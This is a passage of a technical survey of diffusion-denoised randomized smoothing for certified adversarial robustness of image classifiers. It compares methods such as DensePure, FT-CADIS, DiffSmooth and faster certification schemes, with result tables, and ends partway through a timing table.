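Here p(x) is how common images like x are in the data, and the second factor is larger the closer x is to the noisy image y. Suppose a noisy photograph has a 60% chance of showing a cat and a 40% chance of showing a dog. The random process returns a sharp picture of a dog in about four runs out of ten, and if the photograph actually shows a cat, the classifier then confidently votes for the wrong class.

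This also suggests a remedy, which is to run the random process several times on the same noisy copy and let the classifier vote on the results. In the example, a vote over 40 runs gives "cat" about 87% of the time. *DensePure* does this with 40 runs of ten steps each and treats the winner as a single answer from the base classifier. Taking more steps raised certified accuracy with this inner vote but lowered it without the vote. On ImageNet, with the same diffusion model and classifier that Carlini and colleagues used, certified accuracy rose from 59.8% to 67.0% at radius 1.0 and from 31.0% to 42.2% at 2.0. The lower figures come from Xiao and colleagues' rerun of the one-step method, which did better at every radius than the original paper had reported, so comparing *DensePure* with the original numbers would overstate the gain. *DensePure* needs 400 passes through the diffusion model for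 each noisy copy, while the one-step method needs one.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that the true robust region may be much larger than the certified ball. The denoiser only needs to produce some image of the same class, not restore the original, so the region is a union of areas around all such images. This does not enlarge the certified ball, because they still compute it with Cohen and colleagues' formula, which uses only the vote.

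Carlini and colleagues themselves found a case in which many denoising steps beat one without any inner vote. On CIFAR-10, they tried the EDM sampler, a 2022 method that denoises an image in 18 steps without adding fresh noise and needs 35 evaluations of the diffusion model per image. The table shows the accuracy of two pretrained classifiers on the denoised images.

| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
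|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One step | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Wide-ResNet | EDM sampler | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| Vision transformer | One step | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| Vision transformer | EDM sampler | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

The deterministic sampler gave higher accuracy in all six comparisons, so the added randomness, not the number of steps, causes the harm in the standard process. No deterministic sampler can add information about the original image, so the gain must come from making the images easier for the classifier to recognise. The results in the table are consistent with this. The Wide-ResNet, trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs, gained 18 points at σ = 1.0, while the transformer, which had much broader training, gained about 3. These figures are accuracies on denoised images, not certified accuracies, and Carlini and colleagues did not repeat the test on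 ImageNet.

### Training on many noise levels

When smoothing uses a diffusion model for a single step at a single noise level, it is not obvious why the model should beat a denoiser trained for exactly that level. To test this, Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the noise used in training. They then measured the accuracy of a pretrained vision transformer on images that each model had denoised in one step.

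| Noise levels in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 only | 14.5% | 60.1% | 15.4% |
| 1.0 only | 13.9% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Everything from 0 to 0.25 | 84.5% | 14.5% | 9.9% |
| Everything from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| Full diffusion schedule | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

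A model trained at one noise level was nearly useless at the other two, and it was worse even at its own level than a model trained on all three. At σ = 0.5, the transformer labeled 60.1% of images correctly with the model trained only at that level, compared with 68.1% with the model trained on all three and 72.3% with the ordinary diffusion model. Training on very strong noise improved accuracy at the two lower levels but lowered it by about a point at σ = 1.0.

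Lee had found the same advantage in certified accuracy a year earlier by comparing a score network trained on many noise levels with networks trained on one level each. Lee's explanation is that strong noise moves training images into parts of image space that contain few real images, which gives the network practice on unusual inputs. Neither paper tests this explanation, but the result shows that the training method put the 2020 denoisers at a disadvantage.

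### Invented detail at high noise

One-step denoising reduces invented detail but does not eliminate it. Carlini and colleagues suspect that this detail is why their method no longer outperforms others at large radii. When the noise is strong enough to hide the object, the diffusion model may fill in features of another class.

Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, distinguish two ways denoised smoothing can go wrong. In the first, the noise has destroyed the evidence about the class. A good denoiser should then produce varied images, so the votes should spread and the smoothed classifier should abstain or certify only a small radius. This is unavoidable when σ is large. The second is a confident error. The diffusion model may have learned to associate a class with a typical background, so it keeps producing the same wrong object whenever the background survives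 the noise. The vote is then nearly unanimous, and CERTIFY returns a large radius for a wrong answer.

It is hard to measure how often the denoiser changes the object in an image. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, count a denoised image as hallucinated when the classifier no longer gives it the original label. They point out that a classifier trained on clean photographs also mislabels some denoised images that still show the right object, because they look different from its training images, so the count includes the classifier's mistakes as well as the denoiser's.

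Strong noise also hurts performance on other tasks. *Beyond Classification* (2025) tested several of them on unattacked images after denoising. Scores barely changed at low noise, but at high noise the segmentation score, which measures how well a model outlines the objects in an image, fell from 79.3 to 61.3. The image retrieval score fell from 84.5 to 62.0, and the error in estimating depth rose from 0.55 to 0.79.

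### What "off-the-shelf" relies on

Carlini and colleagues trained nothing for their main results, but the published models they used had to meet demanding conditions. The classifier had an advantage over the earlier methods in the comparison because it had been trained on far more images than ImageNet's standard training set contains.

To measure what the extra data contributed, they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two classifiers. One was a vision transformer with 87 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The other was a Wide-ResNet with 36 million parameters, trained only on CIFAR-10, as was the 50-million-parameter diffusion model. They then fine-tuned each classifier on denoised training images. This takes little computation, but the classifier is no longer strictly off-the-shelf.

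| | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method without extra data | 71.0% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% |
| Wide-ResNet | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Vision transformer | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

On CIFAR-10, without extra data or fine-tuning, the method did not beat the best earlier results at any radius. It was nearly level at 0.25 and almost 14 points behind at 1.0. Fine-tuning raised the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy by 6 to 10 points with the same diffusion model, so much of the shortfall came from the classifier's unfamiliarity with denoised images rather than from information lost to the noise. The transformer gained only 2.5 to 3.5 points, since its pretraining on extra data had already made it more tolerant of such images.

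On ImageNet the denoiser seems to matter more. Xiao and colleagues reran the one-step method at σ = 0.25 with a Wide-ResNet that was trained only on ImageNet's standard training set and had an undefended accuracy of 81.5%. It certified 67% of images at radius 0.25 and 48% at 0.75, compared with 56% and 30% for Lee's denoiser in front of a ResNet-50. BEiT reached 76% at radius 0.25. The classifiers and test conditions differ somewhat, but the 18-point gap at radius 0.75 between two classifiers of the same family supports Carlini and colleagues' suggestion that Lee's results were weaker because the diffusion models of the time were not good enough.

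The denoiser must also have been trained on the kind of input it cleans. According to Xiao and colleagues' formula, the ideal random process never returns an image with zero probability under the training data. A diffusion model trained on everyday photographs would tend to pull a noisy medical scan towards such photographs, and more strongly at higher σ. The votes would then probably scatter across classes or settle on a wrong one.

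Other fields can use the recipe if someone has already trained a suitable model. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) applied it to sound recordings, using a pretrained diffusion model, matching σ to a timestep in the same way and denoising in a single step. Its certified accuracy was higher than the baselines' except at small radii with σ = 0.50. Where no such model exists, the user has to train one, which requires many clean examples but no labels. A model trained on too few examples is likely to have the same weakness as Lee's.

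## 2023–2026: raising certified accuracy on images

Carlini and colleagues used a published diffusion model and a published classifier, without changing either, to certify 71.1% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.5, 54.3% at 1.0 and 29.5% at 2.0. Later groups raised all three figures, but almost always by training at least one of the two models.

Methods that retrain the classifier should be judged against a different baseline, a classifier fine-tuned on noisy images and smoothed without a denoiser. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports this baseline for BEiT, the classifier that Carlini and colleagues had used. The fine-tuned BEiT certified 70.2%, 51.8% and 32.0% of images at the same three radii. With 500 test images, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the two approaches perform about equally well. The diffusion model saved the user from retraining but did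 not produce better certificates than retraining.

### Training the classifier on denoised images

One-step denoising leaves an error in the image equal to the error in the diffusion model's noise prediction multiplied by σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* measured the image error on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that it grew with σ, both in L2 distance and on a scale designed to match human perception. A classifier trained only on clean photographs therefore receives less familiar images as the noise increases.

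The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on denoised images with their original labels, as Carlini and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. Jang and colleagues object that some denoised images no longer show the original object. If the denoiser has turned a dog into a cat, training on that image with the label "dog" teaches the classifier a mistake. Their method, FT-CADIS, uses the classifier's own answers to filter the images. For each training photograph, it works as follows:

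1. Add noise to several copies and denoise each one.
2. Keep the copies that the classifier still labels correctly. If there are none, keep the copy with the highest score for the correct class.
3. Train the classifier on the copies kept.
4. If every copy passed, also search near each one for the small change that most disturbs the classifier's prediction, and train the classifier to resist the worst of these changes.

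The filter runs again at every training step, so more copies pass as the classifier gets used to denoised images. On ImageNet, the diffusion model and the classifier's published weights stay unchanged. Training adjusts only a set of small added matrices, which contain 0.9 million values compared with the classifier's 87 million. This technique is called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Removing the matrices restores the original classifier, but each noise level needs its own set.

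FT-CADIS certified 71.9% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 60.1% at 1.0 and 39.4% at 2.0. With 1,000 test images, its gain over Carlini and colleagues at 0.5 is too small to distinguish from chance, but the gain of almost 10 points at 2.0 is large enough to distinguish. It is unclear how much of the gain came from fine-tuning, because the classifiers also differed. The one in FT-CADIS had less than a third as many parameters as BEiT, but it had been pretrained on about two billion captioned images.

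On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, FT-CADIS gave an average certified radius of 0.784, compared with 0.633 for ordinary fine-tuning on all denoised images. Its standard accuracy was lower, at 48.1% compared with 54.4%. To test the filter, Jang and colleagues applied step 4 to every photograph instead of only those whose copies had all passed. Training collapsed, and the smoothed classifier's standard accuracy fell to 11.2%, barely better than guessing among ten classes.

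The covariate-shift paper does nearly the opposite, seeking out difficult denoised images instead of discarding them. Its training procedure adds noise to a photograph, denoises it and calculates how each noise value affects the classifier's error. It then moves the noise a small step in the direction that raises the error, denoises the photograph again and trains the classifier on the result with the original label. The step has to be small because larger steps visibly distort the picture, so the label may no longer fit.

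This method's ImageNet test used only 100 photographs and an 87-million-parameter version of BEiT. The table shows the certified accuracy.

| Classifier training | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 54% | 30% |
| Ordinary denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% |
| Difficult denoised images | 74% | 64% | 40% |

The ImageNet test used 100 photographs, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The table therefore gives little evidence that searching for difficult images helps on ImageNet, particularly at radius 2.0, where nearly all the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning. The CIFAR-10 test used 500 images. At radius 1.0, an unchanged ResNet-110 certified 23.0% of them, ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 42.8%, and searching for difficult images raised it to 46.6%.

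Both methods train with class labels, so they adapt the model to denoised images only for classification. *Beyond Classification* found that performance on segmentation and depth estimation also drops at high noise, and a user who needs those tasks would have to train for them separately.

### Doing without the denoiser

*Certifying Adapters* (Deng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) removes the diffusion model and instead trains a small added network, the adapter, so that the published classifier can handle noisy images. The method freezes every layer of the classifier except the last, which turns features into class scores. Each noisy image goes through both the frozen layers and the adapter, and a newly trained final layer classifies the sum of their outputs. For vision transformers, the adapter is again a low-rank correction, which adds well under 1% to the number of parameters.

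With a large vision transformer, this method certified 75.4% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 65.1% at 1.0 and 36.7% at 2.0. Zhang and colleagues got lower figures of 70.2%, 51.8% and 32.0% by fine-tuning all of BEiT on noise, but the two networks were pretrained differently. The method needs the classifier's weights, so it does not suit customers of commercial services, the users Salman and colleagues had in mind.

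An adapter works well only near the noise level it was trained on. One trained at σ = 0.25 classified 75.8% of ImageNet images correctly at that level, but 37.5% at σ = 0.5 and 0.2% at σ = 1.0. Deng and colleagues therefore combined three adapters with one frozen classifier and trained the adapters further on a mixture of noise levels. The combination scored 73.3%, 62.8% and 41.7% at the three levels, 2 to 4 points below the adapter trained for each level.

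The CIFAR-10 results are a reason for caution. With a vision transformer, Deng and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 92.8% at radius 1.0, while the next-best method in their comparison reached 37.7%. No other work comes near 92.8%, and Carlini and colleagues' transformer labelled only about half of CIFAR-10 images correctly after denoising at σ = 1.0. One possible explanation is that Deng and colleagues added the noise after enlarging the tiny images to the transformer's usual input size, a step that ImageNet photographs don't need. A network can average away most of the noise in an enlarged image, so the radii would not be comparable with other CIFAR-10 results.

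DMAE, which Deng and colleagues include in their comparison, builds denoising into the classifier. Its developers pretrained a vision transformer to reconstruct images with large parts missing, then continued the pretraining with noise added to the images. They removed the part of the network that produces images, added a classification layer and fine-tuned the result. This single network has 304 million parameters, compared with 857 million for the diffusion model and BEiT together. It certified 73.6%, 64.6% and 41.5% at the three radii. The method does not help someone who wants to keep an existing classifier, because the classifier has to come from this pretraining.

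### Several votes on each denoised image

The inner vote in *DensePure* had raised certified accuracy, but at the price of many more passes through the diffusion model. Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar benefit from extra runs of the classifier, which is much cheaper to run. Their method, DiffSmooth, needs a classifier trained on noisy images and works as follows:

1. Add noise of level σ to the image and denoise it in one step.
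2. Make several copies of the denoised image, 21 in the main experiments, and add fresh, usually weaker noise to each.
3. Classify all the copies and average their class probabilities.
4. Count the top class as one vote, repeat from step 1 thousands of times, and apply CERTIFY.

Steps 1 to 3 together act as the base classifier, so only the noise from step 1 determines the radius.

The second round of noise matters because the classifier was trained on noisy images. When Zhang and colleagues gave denoised images directly to their noise-trained BEiT, it certified 60.2%, 43.8% and 22.0% of images, fewer than either denoising with an ordinary classifier or noise training alone. When they added a little noise back and averaged the answers, it certified 77.2%, 63.2% and 37.6%. The inner vote does not help without the denoiser. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained on noise of σ = 0.5, adding more noise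 to images that were already noisy cut the average certified radius from 0.640 to 0.333.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the full denoising process probably returns an image within a bounded distance of the original. They offer this as a theoretical explanation of DiffSmooth's results, but the bound is too loose to explain them, so the evidence for the method is experimental. The bound is never smaller than the distance from the noisy image to the original, so a denoiser that did nothing would also satisfy it.

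Part of the gain comes from running the classifier 21 times for each denoised image instead of once. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested DiffSmooth with only 10,000 classifier runs per photograph, as many as Carlini and colleagues had used. With 2,000 denoised images and five noisy copies of each, it still certified 75.6%, 60.0% and 34.9%. This setup needed a fifth as many passes through the diffusion model, which takes up most of the time. With a ResNet-50, denoising took 553 seconds per photograph, and going from one noisy copy per denoised image to 21 raised the total from 564 to 776 seconds.

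### Trying the strongest noise first

Jeong and Shin's multi-scale smoothing avoids choosing one noise level for all images. It tries smoothed classifiers in order of noise level, starting with the highest σ. If one class wins more than a set share of the votes, usually one half, the method returns that class. Otherwise it moves down to the next σ, and it abstains if no class passes the threshold at any level. One diffusion model can do the denoising at every level.

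The certificate has to account for the levels that abstained. An attacker who cannot change the answer at σ = 0.5 might still push a wrong class above one half at σ = 1.0, and the method would then stop there and return that class. Suppose the level σ = 0.5 gave the answer with pA = 0.95, which alone would certify a radius of 0.82. If the strongest wrong class had 30% of the votes at σ = 1.0, a change of 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.7), or about 0.52, could bring it to one half. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.52. Each level uses the same σ for every image, so the method avoids the error that invalidated earlier schemes with a separate σ for each input.

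A confident mistake at a high noise level is especially harmful because the method accepts it and never tries the lower levels. Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tuned the diffusion model to produce consistent images when the original is recoverable and varied ones when it is not. The varied images split the classifier's votes, so the method moves on to a lower noise level. This approach leaves the classifier unchanged but fine-tunes all 552 million parameters of the denoiser.

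In one of their experiments, standard accuracy rose from 30.6% to 72.5% and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 12.6% to 14.1%, so the benefit is mainly on unattacked images. Jang and colleagues list multi-scale smoothing at 54.6%, 39.8% and 14.6% on ImageNet for radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, lower than Carlini and colleagues' results at every radius. Sun, Mao and Vechev later got 25.2% at radius 2.0 using the same method with different models, so the figures depend strongly on the classifier and denoiser.

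The table compares the methods on ImageNet. The classifiers and the choice and number of test images vary between rows, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Method | Parts that need training | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | None | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| *DensePure* | None | – | 67.0% | 42.2% |
| BEiT on noisy images, no denoiser | Classifier | 70.2% | 51.8% | 32.0% |
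| FT-CADIS | 1% of the classifier | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% |
| Covariate-shift training | Classifier | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| Certifying adapters | Adapter and final layer | 75.4% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| DMAE | Whole network | 73.6% | 64.6% | 41.5% |
| DiffSmooth | Classifier | 77.2% | 63.2% | 37.6% |
| Multi-scale smoothing | Denoiser | 54.6% | 39.8% | 14.6% |

Only *DensePure* beats Carlini and colleagues without any training, and it uses 400 times as many passes through the diffusion model per noisy copy. A user can raise certified accuracy with more computation at certification time or with training beforehand. The better methods work in very different ways, but all reach about 40% certified accuracy at radius 2.0.

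### The diffusion model as the classifier

A diffusion model trained with class labels can classify images without a separate classifier. The user adds noise to the image and asks the model to restore it several times, each time with a different class label. If the image shows a cat, the model should restore it more accurately when given the label "cat" than when given "lorry". For each class y, the diffusion classifier computes an average restoration error

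e(y) = average of w_t · ‖h(x + σ_t ε, y) − x‖² / D

over many noise levels σ_t and draws of noise ε. Here h is the model's estimate of the clean image, w_t is a weight for each noise level and D is the number of pixel values. The probability of class y is then proportional to exp(−e(y)).

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, proved that these probabilities cannot change quickly. Averaging over Gaussian noise smooths the restoration error, which gives the classifier a small Lipschitz constant that does not grow with image size. The certified radius is proportional to the gap between the top two class probabilities. Because that gap cannot exceed 1, the radius cannot exceed 0.39, and it averaged only 0.156 in their experiments. Attacks on the same kind of classifier had suggested that it was much more robust. The bound is pessimistic because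 it assumes that the probabilities change at the fastest possible rate all along the attacker's path.

Randomized smoothing has no such fixed limit, so Chen and colleagues combined the two. The difficulty is that smoothing supplies noisy images, while the restoration error compares the model's output with a clean one. One of their two solutions uses the model's own estimate as the reference:

1. Add the smoothing noise to the image, as usual.
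2. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean image without a class label.
3. Add more noise at a range of levels, and let the model estimate the clean image again for each class label.
4. Return the class whose estimates come closest to the one from step 2.

CERTIFY then counts the answers as usual. On CIFAR-10, the combined method certified 82.2% of images at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75, with a standard accuracy of 91.2%. It used a single published diffusion model and no extra data, and certified 4 to 6 percentage points more than *DensePure* at each radius. DiffSmooth, with a ResNet-110 and also without extra data, had certified 72.0%, 62.8% and 51.2% at the same radii.

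The method leaves the diffusion model unchanged, but it replaces the user's classifier instead of protecting it. It works only for the classes on which the diffusion model was trained. Its computation grows with the number of classes, because each class needs its own restorations. Chen and colleagues reported reducing this computation by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet by reusing the same noise for all classes and discarding unlikely classes early.

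### Matching radii with deterministic certificates

Papers on networks built for deterministic L2 certification often report results at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. The smoothing results on ImageNet start at 0.5, about three and a half times as large, so comparing the headline figures directly puts smoothing at a disadvantage. Certified accuracy never rises with the radius and never exceeds standard accuracy. At 36/255, the certified accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' unchanged BEiT on ImageNet must therefore be between 71.1%, its certified accuracy at 0.5, and 82.8%, its standard accuracy.

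BEiT was pretrained on additional data, so this comparison with networks trained only on ImageNet is uneven. DiffSmooth with a noise-trained ResNet-50 is a closer match, and by the same reasoning its certified accuracy at 36/255 is between 59.2% and 66.2%. A deterministic network must exceed 59.2% at that radius to possibly beat it, and 66.2% to certainly beat it.

On CIFAR-10, the only direct comparison is with an old deterministic method. The cascade of networks that Li and colleagues used as a baseline in 2018 reached 58.7% certified accuracy at a radius of about 0.14. Chen and colleagues' diffusion classifier reached 82.2% at the larger radius of 0.25. Neither method used extra data. Deterministic networks have improved since 2018, so the gap of more than 23 points overstates smoothing's current advantage.

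## 2019–2026: the computing cost of a certificate

Smoothing runs the base classifier many times on every input. Predicting a class usually takes only 100 to 1,000 runs, but researchers typically use 10,000 to 100,000 to certify a radius.

### Predicting and certifying

With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to predict from 100 noisy copies of an image and 110 seconds to certify with 100,000. PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. At the same speed, predicting would take about 1.5 seconds with 1,000 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000.

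The failure probability α also limits how few samples prediction can use. At α = 0.001, PREDICT needs at least eleven samples. It has to abstain after ten unanimous answers, because a fair coin gives ten identical results in a row with probability 2/1,024, or about 0.2%. For eleven, the probability is 2/2,048, just under 0.1%.

A company can certify a few hundred test images once to learn how robust its classifier usually is, and then only run predictions. At the 2019 speed, certifying 500 ImageNet photographs at one noise level takes about 15 hours. The resulting certified accuracy describes the test set, so a user who needs a proof for a particular image still has to run a full certification on it.

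### The diffusion pipeline

Putting a diffusion model in front of the classifier greatly increases the computation needed for each run. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Free* reports that its ImageNet pipeline takes 1.5 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, with a batch size of 32. Taken literally, that figure means 10,000 noisy copies would need a little over four hours. At that rate, certifying the paper's 1,000 photographs at three noise levels would have taken one card about 520 days.

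The figure makes more sense as the time for a batch of 32 copies. Each copy then takes 0.047 seconds, each photograph about eight minutes, and all the ImageNet results 16 days. DiffSmooth's timing supports this reading, since Zhang and colleagues needed 553 seconds to denoise the 10,000 copies of one photograph, or 0.055 seconds each.

Even at eight minutes per photograph, the pipeline is too slow for most uses. A prediction from 100 copies takes about five seconds. *DensePure* runs the diffusion model 400 times for each copy, so it would need more than two days for 10,000 copies.

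### What fewer copies cost

The table compares computing time with the certified radius at α = 0.001. The second column gives the maximum radius, reached when the vote is unanimous. The third gives the radius when the winning class gets 90% of the answers. The times assume that the time per copy is the same at every sample size.

| Noisy copies | Unanimous vote | 90% of the vote | ResNet-50, 2019 | Diffusion model and BEiT |
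|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.76σ | 0.1 s | 5 s |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.11σ | 1 s | 47 s |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.23σ | 11 s | 8 min |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.26σ | 110 s | 78 min |

Cutting the sample from 100,000 copies to 100 reduces computation a thousandfold and the maximum radius by about 60%. Later work on vision-language models makes similar cuts in sample size. The loss is smaller when the vote is less lopsided. If 90% of the copies receive the same label, a hundredfold cut reduces the radius by only 12%, because the vote share limits the radius more than sampling error does. Large samples help mainly on inputs for which the base classifier almost always gives the same answer.

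Many users also don't need the largest possible radius. If σ is 0.5 and the user only wants to know whether an image is safe against changes of up to 0.5, 95 votes out of 100 are enough to prove it.

### Sampling in stages

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, turned this observation into an algorithm. The user fixes a target radius r in advance. After picking a class from a small sample, as in CERTIFY, the algorithm works through stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 fresh copies:

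1. Compute a lower bound on pA from the copies in this stage. If it gives a radius of at least r, certify the image and stop.
2. Compute an upper bound on pA. If even this gives a radius below r, abstain and stop.
3. If neither bound settles the question, go on to the next stage. Abstain if the last stage fails too.

Each of the four stages could produce a false certificate by chance in sampling, so each may fail with a probability of only α/4. This keeps the total at or below α, and the guarantee is as strong as CERTIFY's. With 100,000 copies, the stricter bound would lower the maximum radius, so the last stage uses 120,000. A separate error rate, 0.1% in the main experiments, limits how often the algorithm gives up early on an image it could have certified. That mistake cannot create a false certificate.

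Horváth and colleagues tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 trained on noisy images, at σ = 0.25 and a target radius of 0.25. The first stage settled 75.4% of the images, and only 3.0% reached the last. Certification used about 4,900 copies per image on average, a twentieth of the usual number, and ran 21 times faster. For a network trained to give consistent answers under noise, it ran 34 times faster.

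At a target radius of 0.75, the saving shrank to a factor of five or six. That radius is 3σ, which cannot be certified even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, so the first two stages could only reject images.

The researchers used part of the saved computation to run a better base classifier. They averaged the scores of ten networks with the same design but different random starts, which makes the predictions steadier under noise. At σ = 0.5, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 42.2% to 49.8%. For one CIFAR-10 image, they estimated that replacing a small network with an ensemble of 50 would raise the expected radius by 191%, while running the single network on 50 times as many noisy copies would raise it by 28%.

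Ten networks take ten times as long to run as one, so the algorithm runs the five most accurate first and skips the rest if those five agree. Together with staged sampling, this cut the ensemble's certification time by a factor of 67 at radius 0.25, to less than that of a single network certified in the ordinary way. The proof still holds because the ensemble with this shortcut is itself a base classifier.

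### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Fixed stages still waste copies when the answer becomes clear partway through a stage. But a user can't recompute CERTIFY's lower bound after every copy and stop at the first success, because that bound is valid only for a sample size chosen beforehand. Stopping this way would raise the chance of a false certificate above α.

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, solves this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives a new pair of bounds after every copy, and with probability at least 1 − α all the bounds are correct at once. The user can therefore check the bounds and stop at any time.

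One way to build such a sequence uses an imaginary bet. To test whether pA could equal some value p, a bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes all current wealth on each noisy copy, split between "the classifier returns the top class" and "it returns something else". A correct bet on the top class returns 1/p times the stake, and a correct bet on the alternative returns 1/(1 − p) times. If p is the true probability, these odds are fair, so the bettor's expected wealth stays at one unit and the chance that the actual wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The user can therefore rule out p at α = 0.001 once the wealth passes 1,000, however many copies that takes.

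The bettor splits the stake according to the votes so far, adding half a vote to each side so that no single answer can cause bankruptcy. For example, certifying a radius of σ requires ruling out every pA of 0.841 or less. If every copy gives the same answer, the bet rules these values out after 55 copies. A test with a sample size fixed in advance would need 40, so being able to stop at any time requires 15 more copies in this case.

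Voráček compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1. Each entry is the average number of copies needed to decide whether an image can be certified at a given radius.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages (Horváth and colleagues) | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

Betting needed between a quarter and three-fifths as many copies, with the same guarantee. A second construction updates the bounds only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and gives each successive update a smaller share of α. It needed somewhat more copies than betting in this test, but Voráček proved that it is optimal up to a constant factor, which limits how much further the number of copies can be reduced. Any valid method needs many copies for images whose true pA is close to the value being tested, because distinguishing two nearly equal probabilities takes many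 samples.

Voráček also improved the bound for users who keep a fixed sample size. The Clopper–Pearson interval is slightly too wide because a vote count can take only whole-number values. Voráček removes this excess by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and using it to interpolate between neighbouring counts. For a unanimous vote of 100 copies, a draw of 0.5 raises the certified radius from 1.50σ to 1.55σ without any extra runs of the classifier.

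### Reusing the votes of a related model

A developer who compresses or otherwise modifies a certified network after training would normally have to certify the new version from scratch. Voráček cites 2024 work in which Ugare and colleagues instead transfer certificates between related networks.

Reusing a network's certificate for a closely related network can save computation because the two seldom disagree. If they disagree on at most a share ζ of the noisy copies, the new network's top-class probability is at least pA − ζ, where pA is the original network's. Tightly bounding a share close to zero also takes far fewer samples than bounding one near 0.9. Suppose the original network gave the winning class 90% of 100,000 votes, and the new one agrees with it on all but 10 of 10,000 copies. If each of the two estimates is allowed a failure probability of α/2, the new network's certified radius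 is about 1.25σ. Certifying it from scratch to the same radius would take roughly 28,000 runs instead of 10,000.

The guarantee still holds because both quantities come from real votes. The advantage disappears if the modification changes many answers, and the original network must still be certified first.

### Predicting the vote counts

Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, train a second network to predict each class's share of the vote from the clean image. To get the training data, they ran ordinary smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 training image and recorded the shares. To certify a new image, the method finds the winning class from a small real vote and checks that the second network predicts the same winner. It then multiplies the winner's predicted share by 100,000 and puts the result into CERTIFY's formula as if it were a real count.

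This took 18 to 25 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.5 seconds for sampling, which makes it roughly 450 to 640 times faster. But recording the training votes took 180 to 190 hours. Sampling could have certified nearly 60,000 images in that time, so the method saves time only for users with more images than that.

The results look accurate when averaged over the test set. At σ = 0.5, the smallest of the three prediction networks gave 43.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 42.7% for sampling. Individual radii are much less reliable. Depending on the network and noise level, the predicted radius was larger than the sampled one for 19% to 23% of test images, by an average of 27% to 37%. The sampled radius is a conservative estimate, but usually only slightly at this sample size, so many of the larger predicted radii must exceed any radius that could be proved from the votes.

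The guarantee no longer holds, because the Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for the randomness of 100,000 actual votes, and here it is applied to a network's guess. Bhardwaj and colleagues concede that the method still needs a stronger mathematical basis. The second network is also an ordinary image network with no protection against adversarial changes.

### Replacing the noise with a formula

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, avoid both the noisy copies and the training of a second network. Their method treats the classifier as linear in the neighbourhood of the image:

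1. Run the classifier once on the clean image, and calculate how its internal features respond to small changes in each pixel.
2. From this, work out how Gaussian noise in the pixels would spread the class scores.
3. Convert the spread of scores into a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, using a known approximation called the Laplace bridge.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from this distribution, count how often the predicted class comes out on top, and apply CERTIFY's formula to the count.

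Drawing samples from a formula takes far less computation than running a network. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, the time per CIFAR-10 image fell from 691 seconds to 1.4, a factor of 494. The next table gives Lin and colleagues' timings on an A100 GPU and the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, for base classifiers trained without and with noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10 time | ImageNet time | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
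|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 9.8 s | 123.5 s | 0.8% | 41.4% |
| Betting (Voráček) | 1.2 s | 24.9 s | 4.7% | 40.9% |
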